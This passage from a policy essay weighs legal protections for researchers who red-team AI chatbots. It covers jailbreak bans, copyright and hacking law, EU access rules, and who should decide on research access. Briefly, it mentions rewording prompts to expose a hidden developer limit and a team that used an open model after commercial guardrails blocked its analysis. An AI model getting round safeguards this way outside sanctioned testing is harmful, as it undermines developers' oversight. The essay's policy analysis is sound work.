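There is a reasonable case for a purpose-built ban. It would let prosecutors charge someone who sells a method for getting weapon instructions out of a chatbot, even if no one has been hurt yet, and courts would not have to stretch copyright law to cover a filter. But if the ban protected every safeguard, a developer could make its business preferences legally enforceable by building them into the model. The ban would have protected Anthropic's hidden limit on requests about developing frontier models, and a researcher who exposed that limit by rewording her requests might have broken the law.

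A ban that avoided this would apply only to safeguards against listed serious harms, and only to people who meant to cause such harm or help others cause it. It would not cover good-faith testers, but an express exception would still help them, because a university lawyer can rely on a written rule more easily than on a prosecutor's view of someone's intentions. The exclusion in H.R. 8283 largely depends on the developer's terms, and this exception should not.

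### A medical study stopped after 5,000 prompts

Suppose a university team wants to measure how often a hosted chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in ten languages. It plans to send 20,000 prompts in each language, but the developer closes the team's account after 5,000 prompts in total. If the team divided those evenly, it has 500 answers in each language.

That is too few, because if one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, the team had a 61% chance of finding no dangerous answers in any given language. Even if it found none in 500, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 20,000 answers, the team could expect about 20 dangerous ones, enough to estimate the rate roughly and to show whether one language was several times worse than another.

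The team is asking for relatively little. It needs its account back, and it wants the filters on because it is studying what patients see. It does not need the weights, internal documents or a higher rate limit. At 50 requests a minute, the limit Ansari gives for Anthropic's Tier 1, it could send 200,000 short prompts in under three days.

American copyright law probably does not forbid anything the team has done. If the developer threatened the team under section 1201 for using common prompting techniques, the team might have grounds to call the threat bogus, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. An exemption would make the team's legal position more certain. But it would not stop companies from trying to prevent the research, as 404 Media's *It May Soon Be Legal to Jailbreak AI* noted before the 2024 decision.

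If the team opened a second account after the developer had clearly told it to stay away, it would risk a hacking claim under *Power Ventures*, at least in the states the Ninth Circuit covers. Good intentions would not be a defence, and the Justice Department's policy on security research does not clearly cover medical advice.

European copyright law probably doesn't help the team, because the answers the team wants are probably not protected works. The right to study software might override a contract term that bans testing, but it would not require the developer to keep giving the team access. Britain's planned authorisations cover tests involving illegal images and similar material, so they are irrelevant here.

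A company's own promise might protect the team from a lawsuit. OpenAI's safe harbour covers research on "model issues", while Anthropic's policy excludes tests of its models' behaviour. Neither would clearly get the account reopened, and the verified-access programmes relax filters for cybersecurity, not medicine. The technical safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues drafted would suit this case almost exactly, because the team could have registered its study in advance and appealed against the closure. However, no large developer is known to offer all of it.

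Under the Digital Services Act, the result depends on which chatbot the team is testing. ChatGPT is the only one the Commission has designated, although Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* (2026) predicts that other services with web search will follow. The Commission's list of risks includes users' physical wellbeing, so the team's topic is covered. From January 2027, the team could apply for records of how ChatGPT moderates health questions, or for samples of real conversations. It might learn more about what patients ask from these than from its own prompts. But they would not contain answers to the 195,000 questions it has not sent, and a decision on the application could take almost eight months.

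The argument that ChatGPT's answers are publicly accessible data is untested but more promising, because it might let the team collect them in bulk. The team could also send its partial results to the outside auditor that, according to Search Engine Journal, must examine each designated service every year. The auditor might repeat the test, but the team could not require it to.

The AI Office could demand access to the model under the AI Act and run all 200,000 prompts itself. The team cannot apply for such access. Medical advice is also not one of the four risks that the code of practice requires every signatory to examine. If the developer had admitted the team as an independent evaluator under the code, it could not have closed the team's account in retaliation for the tests. An American auditor hired under the White House accord would not need that account, but would work on the questions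 in its contract.

### Five possible deciders

The person who decides whether the team gets its account back might not be the best person to decide whether a virologist gets an unfiltered model. The comparison below is based on how existing bodies have worked. The entries for an intermediary and for an outside appeal are estimates, because no large developer is known to offer either in full.

| Decider | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Confidentiality | Cost |
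|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency rulemaking | About 16 months | Law and written evidence | Good, but open to political pressure | Poor, since comments are public | High for petitioners, shared by all later users |
| Regulator, on application | Up to eight months for EU data | Good on the law, limited staff for technical work | Good | Good | Mostly public money |
| Tribunal | About four months in France | Can appoint experts | Good | Good, if it can hear evidence in private | High, if each side needs lawyers |
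| Accredited intermediary | Days or weeks, if it vets in advance | Good on research, weaker on the developer's systems | Depends on who funds and selects it | Good, with a contract | Moderate, plus responsibility for misuse |
| Developer, with an outside appeal | Days, then perhaps a month | Best on its own safeguards | Poor at first, good on appeal | Best at first | Low for most applicants |

Rulemaking is thorough but cannot deal with individual disputes. The U.S. Copyright Office lets each participant file up to 25 pages on most classes and publishes all comments, so a developer could not safely use one to explain how its filters detect attackers. The Office works from what participants send and, according to its notice for the current round, does not have to consider late comments. In the last round, it received about 50 submissions on its proposed classes and held three days of hearings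 (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). That is a sensible way to define good-faith research for a whole country, but it could not reopen a researcher's account before the study's funding ran out.

A regulator that reviews applications can assess a specific researcher and model, set security conditions, and fine a company that ignores them. This makes it the natural choice for decisions on deeper access. The European record so far is discouraging. No coordinator is known to have approved an application for internal data, and the unit that enforces the AI Act's rules on models had 36 staff in August. These problems stem from limited resources and experience, and could improve.

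A tribunal would suit disputes in which both sides have already stated their case. Hadopi dealt with both of its disputes in about four months, and the Berlin court that lifted X's quota acted in time for the Hungarian elections. Judges can be quick when a deadline is obvious. An account closure in the middle of a study is similarly urgent, so a tribunal that could order temporary access would be more useful than one that could only give a final ruling.

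Accredited intermediaries would do most of their work before a dispute starts. If a university had vouched for the medical team, the developer would have had less reason to suspect an attack. But only people with institutions behind them might qualify. disclose.io sees this tendency in New York's RAISE Act, which exempts accredited colleges from developers' duties when they do academic research but gives independent researchers no equivalent. It also points to draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST that would give "verified organizations" early access to some abilities. An intermediary could reduce the problem by accepting a record of well-reported flaws instead of a university job, and by publishing how many unaffiliated applicants it approves.

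The developer is best placed to make the first decision about ordinary testing, because it can see what triggered the closure and can reverse it the same day. But it should have to give reasons, and someone outside the company should be able to overrule it. The reviewer would need the developer's logs and the researcher's registered plan, and could see both in confidence. This appeal would need few resources if it covered only registered researchers, and it would fit the medical team's problem better than any other arrangement.

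A month-long review of written submissions from both sides would be a poor way to decide whether someone gets an unfiltered model that can provide information about pathogens. The reviewer can't inspect a laboratory, and a mistake might harm the public, not just the developer. A regulator with technical staff should make that decision, or at least approve the intermediary that does. Slower rulemaking can set the general conditions, such as what counts as good faith and how long a researcher must wait before publishing.

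### Developer control and compelled access

A supporter of developer control would say that wrongly admitting an attacker to an unfiltered model is worse than wrongly refusing a tester, because people may die in the first case, while the second delays a study. An official who orders access usually knows less about the system than the developer's staff do, and each additional person with access is another target for thieves, as the theft of METR's key showed. Governments also hold the developer responsible when its safeguards fail, so it seems unfair to blame it for failures after taking away its control. A company that expects compulsory inspections may also keep fewer records or build fewer versions that outsiders could demand.

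A supporter of compelled access would reply that the developer is judging its own case. The tests the public most needs are those whose results could drive away the company's customers, and the company can always find a security reason to refuse them. Voluntary access also influences the people who receive it. METR admitted that its staff had worried about discouraging future invitations while writing about OpenAI. Attackers do not ask permission, so a refusal mostly stops people who obey the rules. Refusals can also stop defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, commercial providers' guardrails blocked its first attempts at analysis, and it had to use a downloadable model instead, according to disclose.io.

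The two sides are often arguing about different safeguards. The case for control is about unfiltered models and weights, while many of the complaints are about closed accounts and ordinary prompts. It would be consistent to restore the medical team's access and still refuse it an unfiltered model.

The disagreement is partly about how often vetted testers would misuse an unfiltered model. Nobody has published that rate, so each side can assume one that suits it. If misuse would cause $10 billion of harm and one tester in 100,000 would cause it, the expected cost of admitting each tester is $100,000, and a good study could be worth that. If the rate is one in 1,000, the expected cost is $10 million, and few studies would be worth that much. Developers could help by reporting how often verified users abuse their access and how often researchers are refused.

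The two sides also differ on whether an outside body can keep a developer's secrets. Testing on the developer's own servers removes much of the risk of a leak, but it lets the developer watch the testers and perhaps interfere. The Commission can have some logging switched off, which favours the testers. A developer that had just suffered a break-in would probably want that logging kept on, and it would have a fair argument.

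Finally, they disagree about who should pay if compelled access causes harm. Copyright law gives little guidance, because a badly chosen exemption mostly costs the rightholder money. If a regulator orders a developer to open a model to a tester whose agents then attack a hospital, the developer will blame the regulator, the regulator will point to the tester's promises, and the tester probably can't afford the damages. A law that required insurance or a public compensation fund would make compelled access easier to defend. Developers might then accept it if their main objection is the liability, but not if it is the scrutiny.
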